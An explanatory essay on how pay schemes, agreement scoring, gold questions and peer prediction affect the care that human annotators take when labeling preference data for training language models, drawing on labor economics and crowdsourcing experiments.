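The 60% comes from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which presents OpenAI's closer work with its annotators in 2020 as a response to the poor match in 2019. OpenAI selected annotators partly by agreement, explained its own choices to them, and held office hours. After rescaling, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, while the annotators' agreement with them more than doubled. The annotators probably understood the task better, and OpenAI probably also selected people who shared its researchers' taste, but the comparisons themselves changed between the projects too.

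Annotators in the 2020 project agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance, but a company that hires people for agreeing with its researchers should expect a result like this.

Of these projects, the one from 2020 most clearly selected annotators by their agreement with the lab's researchers. The 2022 project's screening test measured how well applicants recognized potentially harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The people that project hired only to test the model were not screened, yet they agreed with each other more than the screened annotators did. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't prove that annotators were carefully selected. The unscreened group may have judged easier comparisons, so the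 difference doesn't show that screening reduced agreement.

In the 2020 project, OpenAI also tried leaving out labels from workers with poorer agreement, but this did not make the reward model more accurate. Agreement scores could still be useful for catching the worst cases, because the company had already fired its lowest performers and leaving people out also reduced the training data. Combining labels from several people helped more. On pairs with enough labels, taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

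NVIDIA reported much higher figures in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for a dataset that preceded the one with the Euro 2024 example. This earlier dataset also had three to five labels per pair. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489, in a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then removed outlying labels and 10% of the pairs, using the same kind of filter as on the later dataset, and kappa rose to 0.843. It reached 0.878 once they also dropped pairs whose labels averaged zero.

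NVIDIA's researchers conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but it would improve agreement among almost any labels. If five annotators chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement even though the labels contained no information about which answer was better. The effect is weaker in NVIDIA's data, which has six degrees of preference and sometimes only three labels per pair. The filtered labels were also good enough to train a reward model that ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. But the score before filtering, 0.489, is a better guide to how often the annotators agreed than the 0.878 after filtering, which mostly reflects which labels the researchers kept.

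### Spotting a careless annotator

Liu and colleagues worked out how much an agreement score reveals about the commitment level η, the probability that an annotator judges a given task with care. Suppose a careful annotator prefers answer 1 with probability p, and an expert who checks her work prefers it with probability q. If she is careful, they agree when both choose answer 1 or both choose answer 2, which has probability

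$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If she is careless, she flips a coin and matches the expert half the time. Combining the two cases and averaging over many pairs gives

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\eta}{2}, \qquad c = \text{average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The number c is close to 1 if nearly every pair has a winner that careful people recognize, and close to 0 if careful people are split. When c is small, η barely affects the score. The table compares a fully careful annotator with one who flips a coin on a fifth of her tasks. The last column shows roughly how many of an annotator's labels an expert has to check to catch the careless one 80% of the time while wrongly accusing a careful one 5% of the time.

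| p and q | c | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 52% | 51.6% | 96,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 68% | 64.4% | 1,060 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 100 |

In the middle row, the two annotators' expected scores differ by less than four points, so distinguishing them reliably takes about 1,000 checked labels. A vendor that checks 50 labels and removes everyone who scores below 66% would remove people largely by chance.

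The same arithmetic shows why a published agreement rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers agreed 73% of the time. Two perfectly careful people would agree that often on pairs where 84% of careful people choose the same answer. Two annotators who each flip a coin on a quarter of their tasks would agree at about the same rate if the pairs were clearer and 95% of careful people chose the same answer.

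Liu and colleagues estimate that checking an annotator takes 100 to 500 labels on three real datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), and far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. These estimates are lower than the 1,060 in the middle row of the table because they are lower bounds for the best possible test, which could use the exact share of careful people who prefer each answer. A company has only the choice of one expert, who also sometimes disagrees with the majority. Comparing the annotator's labels with the true majority preference would reduce the 1,060 to about 290.

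Even the lower bound is expensive. To assess an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would need an expert to redo several hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labeling instead, though someone would then need to check the experts' labels.

They propose giving an annotator some pairs twice and counting how often she makes the same choice. Her probability of repeating herself is

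$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

where δ/2 is the probability that she contradicts herself even when she is careful. In some of their simulations δ is 0.02, so a fully careful annotator repeats her choice 99% of the time and one with η = 0.8 does so about 89% of the time. About 30 repeated pairs would be enough to distinguish them, with no expert involved. It also doesn't matter whether the annotator has unusual taste, as long as her taste is stable.

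Careful people may be less consistent than that. If they changed their minds on one pair in five, the check would need about 290 repeated pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge each pair once by rating the answers separately and once by comparing them directly. A student's ratings matched her direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a separate choice. The change of format probably caused some of the inconsistency, so repeating an identical task should give a higher figure, but 99% seems optimistic for close pairs.

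Neither check works as intended if a careless annotator relies on length instead of flipping a coin. If she always chooses the longer answer, she gets a perfect score for consistency. She also agrees with a reviewer exactly as often as the reviewer chooses the longer answer. If that is 70% of the time, she outscores the fully careful annotator in the middle row of the table, who gets 68%. Even a careful reviewer may choose the longer answer that often, because longer answers are often better. Liu and colleagues simulate their careless annotators, so their results can't show how common this kind of carelessness is.

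### Paying for a good score

Liu and colleagues compare two ways a company could pay annotators more for higher scores. A two-level contract pays a fixed bonus if the score passes a threshold. A linear contract pays a little more for each checked label that matches. They measure both against an ideal case in which the company can observe η directly and pay for exactly the care it wants.

Both contracts get closer to the ideal as the company checks more labels, but the linear one does so faster. With n checked labels, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the two-level contract and $1/n$ under the linear one. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 therefore reduces the loss to about 44% of its former size under the two-level contract and to 25% under the linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the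 $1/n$ rate.

The two-level bonus does worse because an annotator comfortably above the threshold earns nothing for more care, so she takes less care until she is only just safely above it. More checking makes her score less random, which lets her keep a smaller margin. She always runs some risk of missing the bonus through bad luck, and if she dislikes risk, she wants higher pay to accept it. If she cares only about her average pay, a linear contract reaches the ideal no matter how few labels the company checks.

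Unclear pairs make either contract more expensive. If the company aims for η = 0.8, a linear contract needs about eight times as many checks when c is 0.36 as when c is 0.81.

These results come from a mathematical model in which annotators can raise their scores only by being more careful. On a real platform, a linear bonus pays as much for a match the annotator got by guessing what the reviewer would choose as for one earned through care. Other ways of raising the score therefore matter more when a contract rewards the score more effectively.

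### Choosing gold questions

One way to increase c is to check annotators only on gold questions, which have clear answers. If careful people never get a gold question wrong, an annotator with η = 0.8 will miss one in ten, and 16 gold questions would catch her about 81% of the time. Checking those 16 answers takes far less work than checking 1,060 ordinary labels.

Liu, Cai and colleagues give two criteria for golden questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). The answers should be close to certain, so that a wrong answer indicates carelessness rather than a difference of taste. The questions should also look like the others, so that annotators can't take care only on those. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can find ways around a smaller set.

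The selection rule uses a reward model already trained on other people's preference labels. For each pair, the model estimates the probability $\hat{P}$ that people prefer answer 1, and the pair's certainty is $2\,|\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The company ranks the pairs by certainty and uses the top ones as gold questions, perhaps after an expert reviews them. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth it was most certain about.

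They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For half the annotators, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by the rule, with an estimated probability above 0.9999. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both gold questions right received a bonus of half that amount.

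With ordinary-looking gold questions, annotators who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one were correct on 81.1%. With the survey-style checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7.

The difference between those two gaps is less than a third of a question per person out of seven, and with only 45 people in each half, it could easily be chance. The experiment also had no group without gold questions, so it can't show whether gold questions made anyone more careful. It does give some evidence that people who miss a clear question do worse on other clear questions. The remaining seven pairs were clear too, because the researchers chose only pairs on which a reward model gave the existing label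 a probability above 0.9.

This rule leaves out the pairs where careful checking matters most. If a flaw is subtle, most of the people whose labels trained the reward model will have missed it. If six in ten chose the flawed answer, the model's estimate will be near 0.6 and the pair's certainty near 0.2. The gold questions in the experiment had a certainty above 0.9998, so an annotator could answer every one correctly without having to find a subtle error.

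The problem is worse if nearly everyone missed the flaw and preferred the flawed answer for other reasons. The reward model could then predict the wrong choice with near certainty, and the pair could become a gold question with a wrong key. An expert reviewing candidate gold questions might catch the error, but would have to do the checking that the earlier annotators skipped. A company could instead plant flaws itself, as researchers do with seeded errors, so that it knows the right answer even if few annotators notice the flaw. Somebody would have to write errors that are hard to see, and annotators who miss them would have to accept a lower score for a mistake that most of their colleagues also made.

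## Whether pay per task rewards speed over care

An annotator who rarely meets a planted error decides for herself how long to read each pair. Critics who say that a piece rate makes her read too quickly rely on three premises: careful reading takes longer, the extra time is unpaid, and reviewers seldom notice when she reads carelessly. The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if she can spot a wrong date at a glance, she loses no time by catching it, and if her reviewer always looks up dates, she has a reason to check them too.

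### A worked example

Suppose an annotator earns $3 for each accepted comparison. If she reads each pair for 4 minutes, she finishes 15 an hour and earns $45. If she reads for 12 minutes, she finishes 5 and earns $15. Suppose also that reviewers reject 2% of her careful work, which reduces her careful earnings to $14.70 an hour. If they reject a share r of her quick work, she earns 45(1 − r) dollars an hour from it. The two amounts are equal when

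$$r = 1 - \frac{14.70}{45} \approx 0.67$$

Quick reading therefore pays better until reviewers reject about 67% of the tasks done that way. Raising the price per task doesn't change this break-even point, because both hourly amounts rise by the same proportion. At $6 a task, for example, both double.

Hardly any vendor would keep an annotator whose work it rejected that often, so the calculation leaves out her biggest risk, which is removal from the project. Suppose removal would cost her $1,000 in earnings before she found another project, and each rejection has a 2% chance of leading to it. Each rejection then costs her an expected $20 in future earnings, plus the $3 for the task. An hour of careful reading is now worth 5 × (2.94 − 0.02 × 20), or $12.70, and an hour of quick reading is worth 45 − 345r. The two are equal when r is about 9%.

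| Chance that a rejection leads to removal | Expected future loss per rejection | Value of an hour's careful reading | Rejection rate at which quick reading stops paying better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $14.70 | 67% |
| 2% | $20 | $12.70 | 9.4% |
| 10% | $100 | $4.70 | 2.6% |

The break-even rate drops so far partly because a quick reader submits three times as many tasks an hour, so she gets three times as many rejections at any given rejection rate.

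The risk of losing work can make careful reading worthwhile, but only if reviewers reject quick work more often than careful work. Suppose one pair in ten contains a subtle error that the annotator would find if she read for 12 minutes but miss if she read for 4. If reviewers notice one in five of those misses, they reject about 4% of her quick work and 2% of her careful work. Careful reading then pays better if a rejection costs her $100 in future work, but not if it costs $20. If reviewers notice none of the misses, they reject 2% of her work either way, and quick reading is worth three times as much per hour in every row of the table. A reviewer who also reads for only 4 minutes would probably notice very few of them.

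Many annotators spend hours each week waiting for tasks, whereas the annotator in the example can always get another. If the platform gives her only 15 pairs a day, she earns about $44 at either speed. Reading quickly then saves her two hours but earns her nothing extra, so she may be less tempted to do it, especially if she finds the work interesting.

Most advertised jobs pay an hourly wage. Even if the vendor capped paid time at 10 minutes per task, an annotator who read for 12 minutes would go unpaid for only two of them. Under a piece rate, she would earn nothing more for reading for 12 minutes than for four.

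### When an employer can measure only part of the job

Economists call this a multitask problem, after a model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed to explain, among other things, why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could easily measure output. Applied to labeling, the annotator has two duties, finishing comparisons and checking facts, and the vendor can count only the comparisons. She puts effort $t_1$ into finishing and $t_2$ into checking. If the vendor pays a fixed wage w plus an amount α for each unit of effort that goes into finishing, her payoff is

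$$w + \alpha t_1 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where C is the cost to her of the total effort. Most people will do some work willingly, so suppose that C starts to rise only beyond a certain amount of effort. If α is zero, she puts in that amount and doesn't mind how she divides it, so the vendor can simply ask her to spend half of it checking. If α is even slightly above zero, an hour of finishing earns her something and an hour of checking earns nothing, while both tire her equally. She moves all her effort to finishing.

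The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the two duties are perfect substitutes. In practice, an annotator who likes getting things right, or finds clicking through pairs tedious, would give up only some of her checking. In the model, a fixed wage also wouldn't help a vendor whose annotators do nothing willingly, because it removes the penalty for checking facts without rewarding it.

The best-known evidence in favor of piece rates comes from *Performance Pay And Productivity* (Lazear, 1996). It studied Safelite, a large auto glass company that switched its windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates between 1994 and 1995. Output rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what Lazear held constant, and about half of each worker's gain in productivity went to the worker in higher wages. The 2000 version puts the total rise in output per worker at 44%. Part of such a gain can come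 from faster workers joining the company or staying longer, because they earn more under a piece rate.

Safelite could measure the quality of its installers' work as well as the quantity. According to the website Living Economics, a computer system traced each job to the installer responsible, who had to fix shoddy work at his own expense. An installer who rushed a windshield therefore lost time later. Annotators rarely face consequences for missing a factual error in a preference label, because nobody can trace a trained model's wrong date to one comparison among tens of thousands.

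When mistakes are obvious, preference labeling resembles windshield installation. A reviewer can quickly spot an explanation that describes the wrong answer, or a preference for an answer that ignores the question, and send the task back unpaid. The multitask model fits subtle errors much better. Because labeling involves both kinds of error, a piece rate with light review should protect the quality that reviewers can easily see while letting harder-to-check quality suffer.

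Yingchun Wang and co-authors show that manufacturers have used piece rates less in recent decades. They attribute the decline to firms making a greater variety of products and meeting stricter standards for quality and delivery. Labeling work also varies, since projects change often.

### Experiments that changed the form of pay

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three forms of pay on a task that resembles searching for a subtle error. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, looked at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days. A planet passing in front of a star makes the graph dip slightly, and the workers had to draw a box around any dip they saw. Astronomers had inserted artificial dips, some obvious and some barely larger than the random noise, into 250 of the 1,000 graphs.

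Researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to earn a fixed amount per graph, per box drawn or per minute. After a pilot, they had adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings would be roughly equal. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy. Workers could stop at any time, with a limit of an hour or 200 graphs.

| Form of pay | Average earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Share of dips found | Share of boxes that marked a dip | Share of time inactive |
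|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 45.4% | 66.0% | 9.7% |
| 1.97 cents per box | $4.80 | 28 | 48.5% | 63.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 49.7% | 71.3% | 14.9% |

Workers on the per-minute rate spent 62% longer on each graph than those on the piece rate. They found more of the dips and drew fewer boxes where there was no dip. This comparison directly tests the critics' claim and supports it, although the gain in dips found was only about four percentage points. At these rates, a graph cost about 4.6 cents under per-minute pay, 40% more than under the piece rate.

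The faintest dips are the closest match to subtle errors. Piece-rate workers found by far the smallest share of these, while people paid for each box and unpaid volunteers who had looked at the same graphs for an astronomy project did best. Workers paid by the minute did best on the easy dips. Paying for each box gave people a reason to keep looking for faint dips, but also to see dips that weren't there. A vendor that paid annotators for each error they reported would probably get more reports of real errors and more false alarms, and would need someone to tell them apart.

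Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, found no such loss of care in a much larger experiment. They invited 2,700 experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk to spend ten minutes typing fragments of Latin text printed in old, sometimes hard-to-read lettering. Everyone received $2. A third got nothing more, a third got an extra 1 cent per fragment and a third got an extra 5 cents per fragment. Workers without a piece rate submitted about 22 fragments on average, and either piece rate raised that by about 6%.

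The piece rates had no detectable effect on accuracy. Submissions differed from the correct text by about 1.8% on average. Fest and colleagues wondered whether workers were careful only because they feared rejection, so they ran the piece-rate versions again with 400 more people. This time they told workers that they would pay for every fragment without checking it for typing errors and would approve the work automatically. These workers typed just as accurately. The researchers conclude that online workers seem to take some pride in doing a decent job.

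That is a problem for the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which people cut corners whenever nobody is looking. But copying text gives workers few ways to skip effort, because a worker has to look at each letter to type it and so does most of the careful work just by finishing the fragment. By contrast, an annotator can finish a comparison with one click and a short explanation, without looking anything up. A worker searching a graph for a dip can also skip effort, because if she stops early she submits the same blank graph as someone who looked hard and found nothing.

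The workers in the Latin experiment also typed only once, for ten minutes. Pride may hold up less well over months of repetitive work with falling pay. Fest and colleagues describe the wider evidence on the multitask problem as mixed. They cite a field study of Chinese factory workers by Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka that strongly supports the theory. They report those researchers' explanation that, unlike in many other settings, the employer truly couldn't observe quality. They also cite work by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggesting that piece rates can produce better work than fixed wages when workers aren't sure how closely the employer checks.

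### When extra pay buys extra care

In a set of experiments reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) also found that uncertainty about checking mattered. A thousand workers on Mechanical Turk each proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 typos. All of them were offered 50 cents, and after accepting they learned that they would get no bonus, a $1 bonus regardless of how they did, or a $1 bonus if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. The researchers also guaranteed half of the workers their 50 cents if they found at least one typo, and the first typo was always near the top.

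Among workers without the guarantee, those offered the bonus for finding 75% found an average of 1.3 more typos than those offered no bonus. The unconditional $1 bonus raised the average by the same amount but cost more because everyone received it. The researchers paid $1.50 per person with the unconditional bonus and an average of 97 cents when workers had to earn it.

An unconditional bonus shouldn't buy any extra care from a worker who is thinking only about money, because she gets it whatever she does. The effect of the guarantee suggests an explanation. Among workers with no bonus, those with guaranteed acceptance found 1.5 fewer typos. The others apparently worked harder because they thought the researchers might reject poor work, although nobody had told them what counted as poor. Ho and colleagues call this an implicit form of performance pay. Their model of a worker who chooses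 how good to make her work, q, is

$$U(q) = p \cdot \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost to her of doing work of quality q. The two probabilities are her guesses about whether she will get paid. If she believes that better work is more likely to be accepted, raising p gives her more to lose, so she takes more care. If acceptance is guaranteed, the first term is the same whatever she does, so raising p has no effect on how careful she is.

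Ho and colleagues also tested whether workers were simply grateful for an unexpected bonus. In a different task, workers said whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. People who knew about the extra dollar in advance did about as well as people who learned of it after accepting the job, so gratitude probably wasn't the reason. People offered a bonus for getting 80% right did better than either group.

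Implicit performance pay works in the vendor's favor and may be one reason piece rates don't ruin the work. But its effect depends on what the annotator believes her reviewers will reject, and she can learn this from experience. The proofreaders did the job once and never found out what the researchers would have rejected. An annotator who has submitted 500 comparisons knows that reviewers complain about short explanations and never mention dates. She will still fear rejection, perhaps more than the proofreaders did, since she has a job to lose, but the fear will make her write longer explanations rather than check dates.

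A follow-up experiment in the same paper shows how much such beliefs can matter. Some workers could earn the bonus by finding 5 typos, and others by finding 25% of the typos that other workers found. Each article contained 20 typos, so the targets were practically the same, but workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more typos. Nobody had told them how many typos there were, so they may have assumed that 25% meant more than five.

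### Tasks on which effort helps

Extra pay can improve work on a task only if more effort leads to better answers. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive and looked for them by comparing how long people spent with how well they did. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in image comparison. Performance bonuses improved both kinds of work.

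The researchers then tried two tasks on which time and quality weren't related, and bonuses had no clear effect on either. Workers copying out handwriting already got about 95% of the words right, so they had little room to improve. Accuracy was only about 75% when workers transcribed recordings of speakers with heavy accents, but a person who can't make out a word may not do any better by trying harder.

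The form of pay should matter most for errors that an annotator can find, but only if she takes the time to check. A wrong date is one example, because an annotator who looks it up will usually find the mistake. A batch of preference pairs is also likely to include cases where extra time helps less. Almost everyone notices within a few seconds when an answer ignores the question. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics may miss the flaw in a proof however long she spends on it, and no amount of checking will settle a choice that is a matter of taste.

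Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering bonuses, plotting time against quality, and skipping the bonuses if the two aren't related. A lab could do this with preference pairs, but it would need to know which answers were correct. If it measured quality by agreement with other annotators instead, it might wrongly conclude that time didn't help.

The size of the bonus matters too. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus on the 50-cent base did little or nothing. Across the amounts Ho and colleagues tried, workers found about 1.4 more typos per extra dollar of bonus, and most of the improvement came before the bonus reached its $1 maximum. They think small bonuses explain why some earlier experiments found no benefit, including one by Shaw, Horton and Chen that offered 3 cents on a base of 30. The $1 bonus was twice the base pay, while a vendor that adjusts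 a $10 task by $2 either way changes pay by only 20%, so these results are weak evidence that the vendor would get better work.

Raising the piece rate alone has worked less well. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers paid a higher rate completed more tasks but didn't do them any better, as Mao and colleagues recount. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instructions may already have given workers a clear idea of how much they had to do to get paid, so higher pay would give them little reason to do more. This fits the $3 comparison, where doubling the price leaves the break-even point unchanged.

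Mason and Watts compared a piece rate for each task with a quota, under which workers were paid only after completing a whole bundle of tasks. Workers with the quota put in more effort and did better work for less money. A worker who stopped just short of the quota would lose the pay for the whole bundle. A vendor could use the same idea by paying for a comparison only when the annotator has recorded a source for every factual claim in both answers. Annotators would then check claims as part of the task, but someone would have to review the sources, or annotators would soon paste in any link that seemed relevant.

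### Better instructions as an alternative to bonuses

Changing the instructions may improve accuracy more than changing the pay. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. One group received detailed rules, such as that a doorstep could be up to 2 centimeters high and a ramp must have a handrail. Another received an incomplete version of the rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. About half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

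People with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the general standard. The bonus had a much smaller effect, with accuracy of 80.1% for those who could earn it and 78.2% for those who couldn't. It slowed people down from about 2.5 seconds per photograph to 3.1. The detailed rules also took extra time, but less than the bonus did. They helped most on entrances that had a barrier, where accuracy rose from 60% under the general standard to 76%.

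Some of that advantage arose because the researchers used the detailed rules to decide the correct label for each photograph. A person who hadn't seen the rule about handrails and thought a ramp without one was usable would be marked wrong. The comparison between bonus and no bonus doesn't have this problem, since both groups had the same instructions. Laux and colleagues refer to the bonus as higher pay, but everyone received the same base pay, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a higher flat rate.

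In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions. For preference labels, the case for clear rules is strongest where the lab knows what kind of error it is worried about. An instruction to look up every date would help an annotator find a wrong date but not an invented quotation, and under a piece rate, the time spent following it would lower her hourly earnings.

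None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers from a language model. The 90-person experiment on gold questions by Liu, Cai and colleagues did, but it offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show how annotators would have behaved under a piece rate or an hourly wage. The dips and typos are still useful guides, because people can find them by looking longer and the researchers could count them. The size of the effect is harder to apply to preference labeling. A worker looking for a dip needed only a few more seconds per graph, but checking a date means leaving the task to search for it, which may take several minutes, so the temptation to skip the check could easily be larger.

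### Problems that hourly pay leaves in place

Hourly pay has a drawback too, because people can be slow without being careful. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote the company's chief executive, John Barlow, asking what installers were doing all day if they were on the clock for eight hours and spent only two and a half fitting windshields. They spent some of that time driving between customers, but the rise in output after the switch to piece-rate pay suggests that Barlow's suspicion was at least partly justified.

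The workers searching for dips showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Those paid per minute were inactive for about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the others. Excluding inactive time, they still spent roughly 50% longer on each graph than the piece-rate workers, so most of the extra time seems to have gone into looking. The software counted workers as inactive after 30 seconds without any action, though some may have been studying the graph. Similar software could record an annotator as idle while she reads two long answers without touching her mouse, so a vendor that deducts idle time could fail to pay her for careful reading.

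Experts may also have good reasons to prefer a piece rate, as Pareto argues, and the higher wages of Safelite's installers show that workers can benefit from one. But a piece rate rewards fast annotators equally whether they are quick because of their expertise or because they miss errors, and a vendor that keeps the fastest annotators will keep both kinds. For example, a tax lawyer may finish a task in 4 minutes because she sees at once that an answer cites a repealed law, while another annotator may take the same time because she didn't notice the citation.

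Annotators who can choose their tasks may avoid hard ones under any form of pay. With a piece rate, a pair that takes 12 minutes pays a third as much per hour as one that takes 4, and Mercor lists this kind of selection among its objections to paying per task. With an hourly wage, both pairs pay the same per hour, but work on the hard one is more likely to be rejected. If reviewers reject 10% of work on hard pairs and 2% on easy ones, an annotator who wants to stay on the project is still better off skipping the hard ones.

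Fear of rejection drove some workers away from the search for dips. Many who stopped early told Mao and colleagues that they weren't sure they were doing a good job. Some worried that a rejection would hurt their approval rating and their chances of getting other work, and some didn't want to submit bad data. These may well have been the more conscientious workers. A vendor can prevent annotators from avoiding hard pairs by assigning the work and removing the skip button, but annotators can still rush, spending 4 minutes on a pair that needs 12.

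## Whether scoring by agreement rewards conformity

An annotator who takes the full 12 minutes and finds an error still has to decide whether to report it. Scoring by agreement rewards her for giving the answer she expects others to give. That is usually also the answer she thinks is right, because her colleagues have read the same text and most are competent. Two annotators who agree get the same agreement score whether they both judged the pair correctly or each guessed what the other would choose.

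### A polished answer with a subtle error

Suppose answer A is polished but contains a subtle error, while answer B is plain and correct. Each annotator has a 20% chance of spotting the error. Those who spot it prefer B, and the rest prefer A. The vendor compares each annotator's choice with the majority of three peers. The majority picks A if at least two of the three miss the error, which has probability

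$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

An annotator who has found the error therefore matches the majority 10.4% of the time if she chooses B, and 89.6% if she chooses A despite the error. If 5% of pairs are like this one and she finds every error, choosing B honestly lowers her agreement score by about 4 percentage points (5% of 79.2). In the earlier example where careful people preferred the same answer 80% of the time, an annotator lost about as much by flipping a coin on a fifth of her tasks, so a vendor that sees only the scores can't tell these two annotators apart.

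On the other 95% of pairs, scoring by agreement rewards accuracy. Suppose each peer picks the better answer on 80% of these ordinary pairs, so that the majority of three peers is right 89.6% of the time. The table compares three annotators. Two read carefully and are right on 80% of ordinary pairs. The third always picks the more polished answer, which is better on 70% of ordinary pairs.

| Annotator | Agreement on ordinary pairs | Agreement on pairs with a subtle error | Overall agreement |
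|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and reports every subtle error | 73.8% | 10.4% | 70.6% |
| Reads carefully and hides every subtle error | 73.8% | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Always picks the more polished answer | 65.8% | 89.6% | 67.0% |

The honest annotator still outscores the one who judges by polish, so agreement scores do give people a reason to read the answers, and critics who say otherwise are wrong. But her lead would shrink if her peers' mistakes on ordinary pairs also tended to favor polished answers.

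An annotator could also get the top score without hiding anything. If she reads just carefully enough to judge ordinary pairs and never looks for subtle errors, she chooses A sincerely and scores 74.6%. She also finishes sooner than a colleague who finds the errors and conceals them. Agreement scoring may therefore discourage annotators from looking for subtle errors more than it leads them to lie.

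If an annotator thinks more than half of her peers would choose as she does on a particular pair, she can expect an honest choice to give her the best chance of a match. An annotator who spots a wrong date may assume that everyone else will see it too, and report it without thinking about her score. She may become more cautious after losing points a few times for reporting such errors.

### Everyone choosing by the same cue

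If every annotator on a project always chooses the longer answer, one who starts reading carefully will match the others only when the better answer is also longer, so she loses points by using her own judgment. Economists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own behavior.

Honest judgment can also be an equilibrium if most people are usually right, but it pays less. Two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, while two who choose by length agree on all of them. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing using the Peer Truth Serum*, consider it obvious that when pay depends on consistency with other workers, workers do best by all reporting the same answer without doing the task.

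Annotators can converge on choosing the longer answer without talking to each other, because they can all see which answer is longer. They don't all need to start out choosing by length. Suppose the shorter answer in a pair is better, and careful annotators recognize this 80% of the time. If a share g of the peers choose by length, the share choosing the shorter answer is 0.8(1 − g), which falls below half once g exceeds 37.5%. Above that point, an annotator who sees that the shorter answer is better raises her expected score by choosing the longer one, and each person who does so increases the next person's incentive to do the same.

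Something similar happened in the ESP game, in which players earned points for giving an image the same label as a partner. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, recount that players could score well by entering very common labels. The game's designers responded by making those labels "taboo words" that earned nothing. A vendor could likewise use gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better, since anyone who always chose the longer answer would fail them.

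### Scoring an annotator on a forecast

Economists and computer scientists have designed several payment methods, most of which they call peer prediction, that are meant to make honesty pay even for someone who expects to be in the minority. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004, final version 2005) describes an early one. In its example, an eBay buyer has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so she won't report the bad experience if she is rewarded for agreeing with that customer.

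Their solution is to use her report to forecast what the next person will say, and to score that forecast. Suppose a vendor has records of annotators choosing between a polished and a plain answer for many such pairs. When one annotator chose the plain answer, a second annotator also chose it 30% of the time. When the first chose the polished answer, the second chose the plain one 5% of the time. The vendor therefore forecasts a 30% chance that the next person will choose the plain answer if the current annotator chooses it, and a 5% chance if she chooses the polished one. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next person's actual choice.

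The next person has a 20% chance of spotting the error, so her expected scores are

$$\text{choosing B: } 0.2\ln 0.30 + 0.8\ln 0.70 \approx -0.53$$

$$\text{choosing A: } 0.2\ln 0.05 + 0.8\ln 0.95 \approx -0.64$$

She does better by choosing B, even though the next person will probably choose A. Both scores are negative, but the vendor can add the same amount to each without changing which is higher. It can also scale both up to make careful reading worth the effort.

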